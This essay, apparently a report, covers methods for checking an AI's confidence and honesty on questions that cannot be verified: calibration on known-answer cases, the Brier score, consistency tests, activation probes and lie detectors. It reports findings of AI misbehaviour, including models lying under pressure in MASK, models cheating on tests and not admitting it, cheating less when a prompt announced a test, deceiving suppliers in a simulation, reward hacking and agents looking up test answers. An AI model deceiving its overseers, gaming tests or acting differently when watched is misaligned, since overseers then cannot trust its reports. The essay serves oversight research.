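The missing tools don't distinguish drought from a change in the river, so an AI that mentioned only drought and attack would seem to have a stronger case than it does. Tree rings on the hills would be more useful, because those trees did not depend on the river. Suppose narrow rings have a 90% chance of appearing if drought emptied the town and a 30% chance otherwise. If the overseer finds them, the probability of drought rises to about 73%.

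These figures assume that exactly one of the three accounts is right. As with the Great Lakes, there may have been more than one cause, so "drought and a change in the river" should be a separate account. The overseer should also reserve some probability for an explanation that nobody has thought of.

An AI might offer weak rivals that make its preferred account look good. To guard against this, the overseer can open a separate session for each account and ask the AI to make the best case for it, without mentioning which account it preferred earlier. This resembles Chamberlin's advice to adopt every hypothesis as one's own. The sessions will still share the model's blind spots, so the overseer should also ask a specialist whether an important rival is missing.

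The stages need outside checks too, because a language model can easily write a plausible reason why each one was possible. For the drought account, the size of the town's grain stores would give a rough limit on how long people could have lasted after a failed harvest. Extra stages are useful because they give the overseer something to check, but as with any chain of steps, they do not make the account more probable.

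### Language models and the rock record

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Interpretation Bias in Rock Records with Large Language Models*, built a system around GPT-4, a model now far behind the best, to produce rival explanations for geological evidence. They cite Chamberlin's method as perhaps the best remedy in theory, but note that scientists recommend it more often than they practice it, and that even Chamberlin failed to follow it when defending a theory about the origin of the planets.

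The system divides a user's question into several searches, which it runs on the web and in a database of abstracts from thousands of papers on sediments and ancient geography. GPT-4 uses the results to write a report that lists several hypotheses and ranks them by probability. In one example, the researchers asked what had caused a shift toward a monsoon climate in China at the start of the Miocene, about 23 million years ago.

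Experts supplied a little over ten questions for comparing four versions of the system: GPT-4 alone, GPT-4 with the database, GPT-4 with web search, and GPT-4 with both. All four produced several hypotheses and ranked them. The version with both gave richer answers with more references, and the experts thought its work was close to that of a proficient student or researcher.

Wang and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the system can reduce human bias. The experts gave general impressions of quality, but the researchers did not measure accuracy against known answers or test whether geologists who used the system reached less biased conclusions. They report that its rankings generally matched the expert consensus, but the system and the experts relied on much the same literature, so their agreement is reassuring only if the consensus is right. The system might also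 rank a hypothesis highly just because many papers discuss it.

The study shows that even an older model could list several hypotheses that experts found reasonable. It leaves open whether the list usually includes the right explanation, whether the model can work out what traces each hypothesis predicts, and whether it detects an impossible stage.

A version of the seismic trial could answer part of this. Researchers could create new synthetic images, so that no model had seen the answers, and ask a model to interpret each one several times. In a random half of the sessions, they would also tell it to write out how the rocks had changed. They could then compare the interpretations with the true histories to see whether the instruction makes the model more accurate or only makes its stories longer.

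## Measuring calibration on cases whose answers are known

An AI might say there is an 80% chance that a town was abandoned because of drought. How far an overseer should trust that number depends on the AI's calibration, which the overseer can't measure from the AI's answers alone, however many there are. The overseer also needs known-answer cases, which are questions that resemble the uncheckable ones but whose answers the overseer knows.

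### Why answers alone cannot show calibration

Wang (2026) gives a short proof in *The Verification Tax*. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 claims about extinct animals, each with 80% confidence. In one world, 800 of the claims are true and the AI is calibrated. In another, the animals lived differently and only 500 are true, so the AI's confidence is 30 percentage points too high. The AI learned from the same texts and received the same questions in both worlds, so its answers and stated confidence are identical.

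Any method that looks only at those outputs must give the same estimate of the calibration error in both worlds, although the correct values are 0 and 0.30. If the estimate is V, its errors in the two worlds add up to at least 0.30:

|V − 0| + |V − 0.30| ≥ 0.30

So the estimate is wrong by 0.15 or more in at least one of the worlds. Asking the AI more questions doesn't help, because the extra answers are also the same in both worlds. It also doesn't help to ask the AI to rate its own work, check whether it repeats an answer, or inspect its internal numbers. A second AI acting as judge has the same problem if it sees only the questions and answers.

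Wang says the worst-case error of such a method is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would require a calibration gap of 1, which an AI could reach only by being completely certain and always wrong. If an AI always states 80%, the gap cannot exceed 0.8, so the guaranteed worst-case error is 0.4. The argument from identical outputs holds with either figure.

The proof shows only that no method based on outputs works in every possible world. An overseer who can rule out some of those worlds may still learn something. Logic alone rules out a few, since a claim and its opposite can't both be true or both be false. For example, an AI that gives 70% to each of 100 claims and 60% to each of their opposites is overconfident, because its average confidence is 65% and exactly half of the 200 statements are true.

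A judge with knowledge of its own can also help. If a judge is right about nine fossil claims in ten, its verdicts are evidence about which world is the real one. But the overseer still needs known answers to learn that success rate, because it can only be measured by comparing the judge's earlier verdicts with correct answers.

Wang also ran experiments with multiple-choice questions. On a large set of exam questions, the models' confidence predicted whether they were right, but in most comparisons it did not significantly predict how far their confidence was off. This is weak support, and less convincing than the proof, because the correlations covered only a handful of confidence levels and some were fairly large.

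### Sites whose users can still answer

Archaeologists have for decades tested their inferences on cases whose answers are known. In a study published in 1973, Robson Bonnichsen mapped a campsite in Alberta, Canada, that a Cree family had recently left, and interpreted it as if it were an ancient site. He then asked Millie, who had lived there, to judge the results. Lucas and Olsen retell the experiment in *The Case Study in Archaeological Theory*.

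The camp had two cooking areas, two refuse areas and two tent areas, so Bonnichsen concluded that two families had lived there, one with a boy and the other with a boy and a baby. In fact only one family had lived there. Millie lived in the camp with her teenage daughter and eight-year-old son. Her husband and two older sons worked in nearby coal mines and came at weekends, when the older sons slept in the second tent. Activity had shifted from one part of the camp to the other because somebody had shot a deer and brought it back for processing, not because a family had left.

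Bonnichsen also mistook one area for a horse corral and a strip of rawhide for a snow goggle. He thought some dynamite wire had been used for snares, but it had been a toy. The daughter had made the carvings on the trees, which seemed to be symbols of a nearby power line.

The paired hearths, refuse heaps and tents all relied on the same assumption, that each family leaves one set of remains, so they were not three independent pieces of evidence for two families. Without Millie, nobody would have had much reason to doubt that assumption.

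The experiment doesn't give an error rate, because Bonnichsen chose to discuss only the wrong interpretations. Many others were correct, but a reader can't tell whether the wrong ones were a tenth of the total or half. The answer key is also limited, since Millie answered only the questions that interested Bonnichsen, as Lucas and Olsen point out. They also ask why her memory should be trusted over the objects themselves.

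Millie's Camp is now useless as a test for an AI, since a language model may have read the published answers. An overseer would need a new site and unpublished interviews. Even then, food packaging with brand names would make a recent camp easier to interpret than an ancient one.

### Blind tests of stone tools

Other archaeologists make the evidence themselves. One person uses new stone tools to scrape hide, cut reeds or carve bone. An analyst who doesn't know the tools' history then examines the worn edges under a microscope and tries to work out what each tool was used for.

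*On the importance of blind testing in archaeological science* (Evans, 2014) collects the results of such tests. On average, analysts identified the material in about 50% of cases, the direction of movement in 69%, and both in 43%. These figures measure accuracy, but measuring calibration would also have required the analysts to give a probability for each answer.

The tests behind the average varied widely in difficulty. Some of the best scores came from tests with only three kinds of material, where a random guess would be right a third of the time. Using fresh tools may also make the tests too easy, because the tools haven't spent thousands of years in the ground. When John Shea and a colleague tumbled tools to imitate trampling, 38% of answers were fully correct, compared with roughly 60% to 70% in Shea's earlier tests.

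A test that looks blind can still leak answers. In a 1981 test, an analyst named Vaughan examined tools he had used himself four months earlier, on the grounds that he had since forgotten the details. He reported nine errors on 32 tools, but a later publication gave five errors on 28, and Evans could not explain the difference.

An analyst's score also depends on what they do when unsure. In a 1990 test, Douglas Bamforth correctly identified the material on 17 of 29 edges, or 59%, but he had marked five "unknown". Leaving those out raises the score to 17 of 24, or 71%. Evans advises analysts to guess more in tests meant to improve the method than in real work, where they should answer only when confident. A test of an AI can mislead in the same way if its instructions encourage the AI to guess more or less often than it would in real use.

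### Simulated cases and new discoveries

A simulation gives the overseer a complete answer key, as the synthetic seismic image did for its researchers. It can also provide the correct probability, which no real case does. A real company either defaults on its debts or doesn't, and neither outcome shows whether a forecast of 12% was reasonable.

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds three simulated worlds, including one about company debt. The simulation sets all the facts that determine whether a company defaults, but the model receives a memo with only some of them. Different sets of hidden facts fit the same memo, and the researchers can calculate how often they lead to default. For one healthcare company, the probability of default given the memo is 12.3%, so a model that states 40% is wrong even if the company defaults.

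Exact probabilities also help expose cheating. An AI agent with access to a test's files may look up the answers. Suppose a memo describes a paper with an 86% chance of acceptance that the simulated reviewers happened to reject. An agent that copies "reject" gets full marks against the answer key, but across many papers with the same memo, "reject" would be right only 14% of the time. Dai and colleagues found that agents that looked up the answers could reach perfect accuracy but scored below the best honest forecaster when judged against the true probabilities.

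A simulation follows rules that its designers wrote, so a model could learn those rules well and still misjudge real debts, fossils or ruins, whose causes nobody recorded.

Real discoveries avoid this problem if they come after the model's training data ends. For example, an overseer could ask a model trained before 2024 whether the adult with the bracelet at Pompeii was a woman, and compare its answer with the later DNA result. The correct answer can still leak to the model through a conference talk, an early draft of the paper, material that the developers added later, or a web search. The answer key may also change. The 2021 dates for the seeds at White Sands would have counted as correct until the pollen dates of 2026 suggested that some of them were more than 1,000 years too old.

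Selection is harder to fix than leakage. Discoveries that overturn an old belief get more attention than tests that confirm one. A model that accurately reports the evidence available before 2024 would do badly on a list of surprises and look more overconfident than it is. To avoid this, the overseer can choose the questions before anyone knows the results. If a laboratory has 40 skeletons waiting for DNA tests, the model can state the probability that each is female, and the overseer can score all 40 answers, including those where the result is unsurprising. Researchers can also hide part of a record they already have, such as the date of an inscription, though the model may have seen the date elsewhere.

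### A score that rewards honest probabilities

The overseer can score the stated probabilities against the known answers with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to a claim scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false, and one who always states 50% scores 0.25.

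Suppose an AI believes that a claim has a probability *q* of being true but states a probability *p*. The score it should expect is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The AI can't change *q*(1 − *q*), which reflects its uncertainty about the claim. It can make the other term zero, but only by stating exactly the probability it believes. If it thinks the claim is 70% likely to be true, its expected score is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

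Squaring is essential because scoring by the plain distance between the probability and the outcome would reward exaggeration. The same AI would then have an expected score of 0.42 for honestly stating 70% and 0.30, a better score, for claiming certainty.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and the overseer should separate them. For forecasts sorted into groups by stated probability:

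Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

When claims are grouped by stated probability, miscalibration is the average squared gap between that probability and the share of claims in the group that are true. Discrimination measures how much that share varies between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is 0.25 when half of the claims are true.

Suppose an AI sorts hypotheses into two equal piles, and 75% of the hypotheses in one pile and 25% in the other are true. If it states those figures as its probabilities, its score is 0 − 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.1875. If it sorts them just as well but states 35% and 10%, its score is about 0.279, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

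### How many cases are enough

Suppose an AI gives 60 known-answer claims a probability of 80% each, and 42 of them are true. That is 70%, which looks like overconfidence. If the AI were calibrated, the share of true claims would vary by chance with a standard error of:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60) = 0.052

The shortfall of 0.10 is about 1.9 standard errors. A calibrated AI would do at least this badly about 4% of the time, so the result is suspicious but not firm proof. The AI's true success rate on such claims could plausibly be from about 57% to 80%. If 168 of 240 claims were true, which is also 70%, the shortfall would be 3.9 standard errors, and chance would be a poor explanation.

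This calculation assumes that the claims are independent. Suppose the 60 claims concern six sites, with ten claims about each. One false assumption can make many claims about the same site wrong, as it did at Millie's Camp. If the correlation between errors at a site is 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The 60 claims then provide only as much information as about 21 independent ones, and the gap shrinks to 1.2 standard errors. An overseer should therefore spread the claims over many sites, with only a few about each.

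Measuring calibration takes more cases when an AI is very accurate. Suppose two AIs both state 99% confidence, but one is right 99% of the time and the other 98%, so the second is wrong twice as often as it should be. In a test of 50 claims, the calibrated AI has a 61% chance of a perfect score and the overconfident one has a 36% chance, so a perfect score does little to distinguish them. Wang shows that if an AI's error rate is ε, an overseer needs at least roughly 1/ε cases to detect miscalibration of about that size, which is about 100 cases for an AI that errs 1% of the time.

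Estimating the calibration error across the whole range of confidence is harder still, because the overseer must divide the cases among many confidence levels. Wang finds that the error of the best possible estimate shrinks only with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving that error takes eight times as many cases. If the overseer can choose which confidence levels to test as results come in, halving it takes only four times as many.

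### What a large biological test found

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) at the company Edison Scientific ran a large-scale test of this kind in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* They built EDB-Bio, a set of biological hypotheses that real studies have tested. A typical hypothesis is that a drug increases the activity of a particular gene in one type of cancer cell. The researchers hide the experiment that tested the hypothesis and show the model up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant. The model then gives a probability that the hypothesis is true.

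The hypotheses come from three fields: the effects of drugs on genes, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and the links between genetic variants and human traits. Each field has 2,000 test cases, and half of the hypotheses in each are true.

The table shows the average results. AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and how often the model is right.

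| Forecaster | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 before training | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 |
| Qwen3 trained with the Brier score | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3 trained as a classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked the hypotheses much better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than if they had answered 50% every time, and the differences were statistically significant. Both models gave probabilities that were generally too low, like the AI that stated 35% and 10% in the example above.

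The low probabilities may have been partly reasonable, because only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the cancer-gene measurements in the original data show the effect in question. The researchers raised the share to 50% for the test, so a model that started from the original rates would start too low. Claude Opus 5 did worst in those two fields. For genetic variants, where the source catalog consists mainly of positive findings, its Brier score was 0.202, clearly better than 0.25. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but made their rankings worse, so the unusual mix of cases is probably not the whole explanation.

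Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3, a smaller model with public weights, by rewarding it according to the Brier score of each probability it stated. Its calibration error fell from 0.310 to 0.032, and its rankings improved too. They also trained a version that produces a probability directly instead of writing one, using a different strictly proper scoring rule. This version had the best Brier score and rankings but was less well calibrated.

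A simpler remedy is to convert the stated probabilities afterwards without changing the model, for example by reading every 35% as 75%. The converted probabilities were almost as well calibrated as those of the trained models. But conversion can't improve the rankings, and working out the conversion requires known answers.

A model could score well overall and still reason poorly about individual pieces of evidence. Every model, including the classifier, changed its probabilities more in response to new results than the outcomes justified. Random variation in the models' answers explains some of this apparent overreaction, but not the classifier's, because its answers do not vary in that way.

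Some test answers also leaked into the training data, where the hidden result for one hypothesis could appear among the evidence for another. This affected 53% of the test cases on genetic variants. When the researchers removed the affected cases from all three fields, the trained models' average Brier scores changed by no more than 0.005, so the leak does not explain the models' success.

#### A field the model has not seen

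To see whether the improvement would carry over to a new field, the researchers trained each classifier on two of the fields and tested it on the third. The classifiers kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration that training on all three fields had produced, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination (10%, 0% and −7%). They had learned a suitable range of probabilities but not which hypotheses in the new field deserved the higher ones. Only one of the three did better than assigning 50% to every hypothesis.

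Even the success with calibration may be less general than it looks. Igoe and colleagues note that half of the hypotheses in every field were true, which may explain the success. A model that had learned only to keep its probabilities centered on 50% would also have looked better calibrated in the new field.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model can also avoid error by declining to answer, as Bamforth did with five of the stone tools. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models fail to do this with a "hallucination rate", the share of the questions a model cannot answer correctly on which it guesses. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus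 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Leading models therefore differ greatly in what they do when they lack an answer. But a model with a lower rate is not necessarily more reliable when it gives an answer, because the rate leaves out the questions that the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on five of the other ten, a rate of 50%. Another answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on six of the other 60, a rate of 10%. When the first model gives an answer, it is right 95% of the time, compared with 87% for the second.

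The rate of guessing also differs from calibration, because a guess can be honest if the model gives it a low probability. For questions whose answers can't be checked, an overseer would want to know both how often a model guesses and how much confidence it reports when it does.

### From checkable cases to uncheckable ones

All these tests assume that an AI treats uncheckable questions the way it treats known-answer cases. Nobody can confirm this directly, but a blind test of stone tools shows how a similar assumption can fail. In *'Blind' perspectives on microwear formation on southern African lithic raw materials*, Taipale, Lepers and Rots (2026) gave 22 tools made from five kinds of rock to an analyst who had mainly studied flint. The analyst scored 80% on two unfamiliar rocks that break much like flint, but only 25% on dolerite, a volcanic rock, and could not identify the movement or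 the worked material for any of the dolerite tools.

The study involved one analyst and only three dolerite tools, so the exact figures mean little, but the order of the results is more useful. The analyst did better on the two unfamiliar rocks that resemble flint than on quartz, which the analyst had some experience with. Performance seems to have depended on whether wear forms on the rock as it does on flint, not on whether the rock was new. An overseer should therefore choose test cases in which the traces form and decay as they do in the real question. For example, questions about feather color are a poor test for claims about the color of dinosaur skin.

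The share of true claims may also differ. Suppose an AI is calibrated on a test in which half of the claims are true. Claims that it gives 80% have odds of 4 to 1, and since the starting odds were even, its judgment has a Bayes factor of 4. Now suppose that only 10% of the uncheckable claims are true, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. If the AI judges the evidence equally well but still assumes even starting odds, its 80% claims have these odds:

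4 × 1/9 = 0.44, a probability of about 31%

The overseer usually doesn't know what share of uncheckable claims is true, so it is worth repeating the calculation with several plausible values.

Known-answer cases may also be easier. Researchers tend to know the answer to a question because good evidence survived, whereas questions that stay open often have poor evidence. An overseer can partly correct for this by removing evidence from the known-answer cases until they have as little as the open ones. A calibrated AI should then become less confident.

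An AI could also learn in training to be careful on checkable questions and to tell confident stories on the rest, since feedback favors true answers only where the judge can recognize them. Or it might recognize a test from its format and be more careful only then. To look for obvious differences, the overseer can mix the known-answer cases with real ones and ask another model to separate them. If the other model succeeds, the AI under test might be able to as well, and the overseer should rewrite the known-answer cases.

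The assumption is easier to defend when the overseer has tested how calibration changes with distance from familiar material. The overseer can start with questions close to the AI's training and move step by step toward the uncheckable ones, for example from living birds to recently extinct birds to well-preserved dinosaurs. If calibration holds at every step, the overseer has some reason to expect it to hold a little further. If it worsens steadily, the overseer should expect it to be worse still on the uncheckable questions and discount the AI's confidence accordingly.

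## Checking whether an AI says what it believes

An overseer who can't find out whether a claim is true may still be able to find out whether the AI believes it. Checking a claim about an abandoned town, for example, requires evidence about the town, and most of that may be gone. But the overseer can still test the AI's honesty by questioning it and comparing the claim with whatever else it treats as true.

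Suppose an AI writes in a museum's press release that drought emptied a river town. When asked directly in another session, it says there is a 40% chance that drought was the cause. The overseer then has good reason to think that the press release overstates the AI's own view, despite having learned nothing new about the town.

People disagree about whether AI systems really believe anything, but a practical definition is enough for the tests below. An AI believes an answer if it gives that answer consistently when it has no incentive to say something else, and if the answer also shapes its other answers.

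### Asking with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, made this comparison on about 1,500 examples. Each example concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that creates a reason to state a falsehood, such as a request for a press statement that the truth would spoil.
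2. Ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no.
3. Have another language model read each reply and record which answer it commits to.
4. Compare the answer given under pressure with the neutral ones.

An answer given under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers. If the neutral answers disagree with each other, the model has "no belief" on the question, and if it dodges the question under pressure, it is "evasive". Neither result counts as a lie. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the six forms of pressure. In one, the model has to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another it can stand by a false answer it gave earlier.

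Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of cases, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Grok 2 in 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). The researchers think developers' design choices explain much of the difference in honesty. An AI that knows a subject may therefore still not report what it knows honestly. Small differences between models mean little, because the automated scoring agreed with human scoring on only 86.4% of a sample of 150 examples.

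The honesty score doesn't depend on the correct answer, so an overseer could use the same steps on claims that nobody can check. MASK leaves out debated questions, which would require a change to the method. If an AI thinks there is a 55% chance that drought emptied a town but writes "drought emptied the town", it has exaggerated without contradicting itself by MASK's rules, so the overseer should ask for a probability in both the neutral questions and the report. A result of "no belief" would also be useful, since a confident report is suspicious if the AI's neutral answers keep changing.

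### Asking linked questions

If an AI gives the same false answer whether or not it is under pressure, the overseer can ask other questions whose answers depend on the disputed answer. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. If someone in the south asks it for directions to the capital, it should send them to Paris.

Linked questions about probability are especially useful for uncertain claims. Drought can't have emptied the town unless there was a drought, so:

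P(drought emptied the town) = P(drought happened) × P(it emptied the town, if it happened)

If the AI gives the two parts 60% and 50% in separate sessions, it should give the whole claim 30%. If it reports 80% for the whole claim instead, at least one of the three numbers is wrong, and the overseer can see this without knowing anything about the town.

In 2023 the computer scientists Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr used checks like these on tasks where correct answers are hard to obtain. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better, then worse, then better again, which is impossible because a record can't get worse. A chess program gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions.

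These contradictions were probably mistakes rather than lies. A language model's answers vary with the wording of the question and with chance, so the overseer should ask each question several times to learn how much the answers normally vary. A contradiction larger than that needs an explanation, which may still be confusion.

Consistency is also weak evidence of honesty, because a capable liar keeps a story straight. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think that questioning a model in several ways is often enough to establish what it believes. They add that this may fail when the model is keeping up a lie, which is when the overseer most needs it to work. Separate sessions make such a lie harder to maintain, because the AI can't see what it said before. (Comparing the answers of different AI models raises other problems, which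 the next section covers.)

### Asking an AI to report its own misconduct

The overseer could ask the AI whether it has been honest, but this works poorly with models that have not been trained to confess. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

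Developers can train models to report their own faults. In 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to follow each answer with a separate report, called a confession, on whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer, so the model had little to gain from hiding one. In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases.

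That figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a hypothetical 20% of cases, it would have concealed 22% of its misconduct. A model also can't confess to a fault it hasn't noticed, so this training does little about sincere mistakes.

When an AI's work leaves a record, the overseer can check the AI's account of the work against it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 through tests that tempt a model to cheat. An automated grader flagged some runs, but the model's account of its work was so convincing that peralice at first suspected the grader was wrong. The code turned out to use different numbers from the account, and the differences mattered.

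peralice also measured how often the model cheated when the prompt announced a test. In one environment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an added line described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The tests took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, an honesty test that looks like a test will make some models seem more honest than they are in ordinary use. An overseer should therefore check confessions on routine work that happens to leave a record, and use the results to decide how far to trust the AI's reports on work that doesn't.

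### Reading internal activity

All these methods rely on what the AI writes. Researchers have also tried to read its beliefs from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, described the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, but the people still see a diamond.

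The developers could train a "reporter" to answer questions from the AI's activations, using cases where people know what happened. But a reporter that says what the AI knows would do just as well in training as one that says what a person watching the camera would conclude. Their answers differ only when people are mistaken, and the training cases include no such mistakes. For the same reason, an overseer who tests a reporter on cases with known answers can't tell which kind it is.

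Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way around human answers in 2022. They searched a model's activations for a pattern that assigns probabilities to a statement S and its opposite while keeping this quantity small:

(P(S) + P(not S) − 1)² + min(P(S), P(not S))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should. The second term rules out the useless solution of always answering 50%. Truth meets both conditions, but so can other properties, such as whether a particular person would agree with S.

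#### Labels without human answers

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, also use consistency, but they apply it to the model's predictions and not its activations. Their program starts with a few examples, typically eight, randomly labeled true or false. It then adds or changes one label at a time, looking for a set with a high score:

Score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

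Mutual predictability is high when the model can guess each label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The constant α sets how much weight mutual predictability gets relative to avoiding contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. Finally, the researchers train the model on the labels it has produced.

On sets of math solutions and common misconceptions, this method worked as well as training on correct answers. It also worked on a task that people do badly, which is telling which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The model was right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for human judges. This last result matters most for an overseer because it shows that the method can recover knowledge the overseer lacks.

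The method finds whatever idea best organizes the examples for the model. It did no better than chance when Wen and colleagues secretly defined good poems as those that mention the sun. For claims about Neanderthals, the method might find "what archaeologists accept" instead of "what is true". Wen and colleagues could rule out this kind of mix-up using correct answers, which nobody has for uncheckable questions.

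#### Neither true nor false

A more common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that labels activations as true or false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested probes on 16 open models with statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. Common probes did moderately well on the subject they were trained on, but often failed to transfer to the other two.

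The common probes also had no category for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad invented statements of this kind, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", and the probes often confidently labeled them true or false. A new probe with three categories, "true", "false" and "neither", performed and transferred better. It found a separate signal for "neither", and the patterns for true and false were not simple opposites.

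A reliable "neither" signal could show an overseer when an AI has no settled view on something it states confidently. But invented names are an imperfect substitute for open questions. A model may recognize "Staakess" as an unfamiliar word, whereas it has read a great deal about Neanderthals, much of it contradictory. The models were also small, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), so larger ones may differ.

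#### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. When the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

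The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

Anthropic's December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already uses monitors built on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. The need for them is growing because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Overseers can investigate when a translation looks worrying, but they shouldn't take a reassuring translation as proof that the model is honest.

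Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how hard the results can be to use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that readings of the model's activations linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behavior, so readers can't tell how much better or worse the model would act outside a test.

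### Who tests the lie detector?

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a more basic objection. To test a lie detector, researchers need examples they know are lies and examples they know are honest. Smith and colleagues argue that no good set of such examples exists for strategic deception, in which an AI tries to create a false belief to achieve something.

The missing information matters a great deal. Suppose that an AI's report has a 20% chance of being a lie, and that the detector raises a false alarm on 5% of honest reports. If the detector stays silent, the chance that the report is a lie depends on how many lies it catches:

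If it catches 90%: 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.76) = 2.6%  
If it catches 10%: 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.76) = 19%

Without known lies to test a detector on, an overseer can't tell whether its failure to flag a statement is strong evidence that the AI is being honest or almost no evidence.

Known lies are hard to collect because an AI can make a false statement without lying, for instance when it is playing a role. In one MASK example, a secret service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the US president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's false answer included stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked models directly, the larger and newer ones classified most kinds of MASK prompt as unlike anything they would meet in real use.

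A prompt can also change what the AI believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept saying so under most questioning, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed its belief about itself. If so, a test that compared its answers before and after the prompt would wrongly record a lie. An AI may also give a false answer by learned reflex, as an opossum plays dead, without aiming to deceive anyone.

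Smith and colleagues consider several replies:

- **Look for statements the AI believes to be false, and ignore its intentions.** This avoids the question of motive, but researchers still have to establish what the AI believes.
- **Use its written reasoning.** A model that writes down a plan to deceive has supplied a clear label. But a detector tested only on such cases may miss deception that the model never writes down, and newer models can do more without writing.
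- **Train a known belief into a model, then train it to lie about it.** Researchers must still check that the model acquired the belief, and the better it hides the belief, the harder this becomes.
- **Study actions.** An AI that acts on one belief while stating another gives itself away, as a person would.

The last reply looks the most promising, and more evidence for it appeared in 2026. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a simulation in which each model ran a vending machine business for a year. All three deceived suppliers. Grok 4.7 made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy, which is much better evidence of knowing deception than one false sentence. However, the model may have treated the simulation as a game.

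Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. Researchers can often confirm cheating from code or logs, so they can measure how well such a probe detects it, which supports using the probe for that purpose. They would need examples of an AI knowingly overstating the evidence for a drought to find out whether the probe also detects that.

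Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can yet show that detectors work on strategic deception, not that detectors will fail. Their objection is therefore strongest against using detectors to certify an AI as honest. A detector that sometimes leads the overseer to a lie they can confirm is still useful, even if its overall accuracy is unknown.

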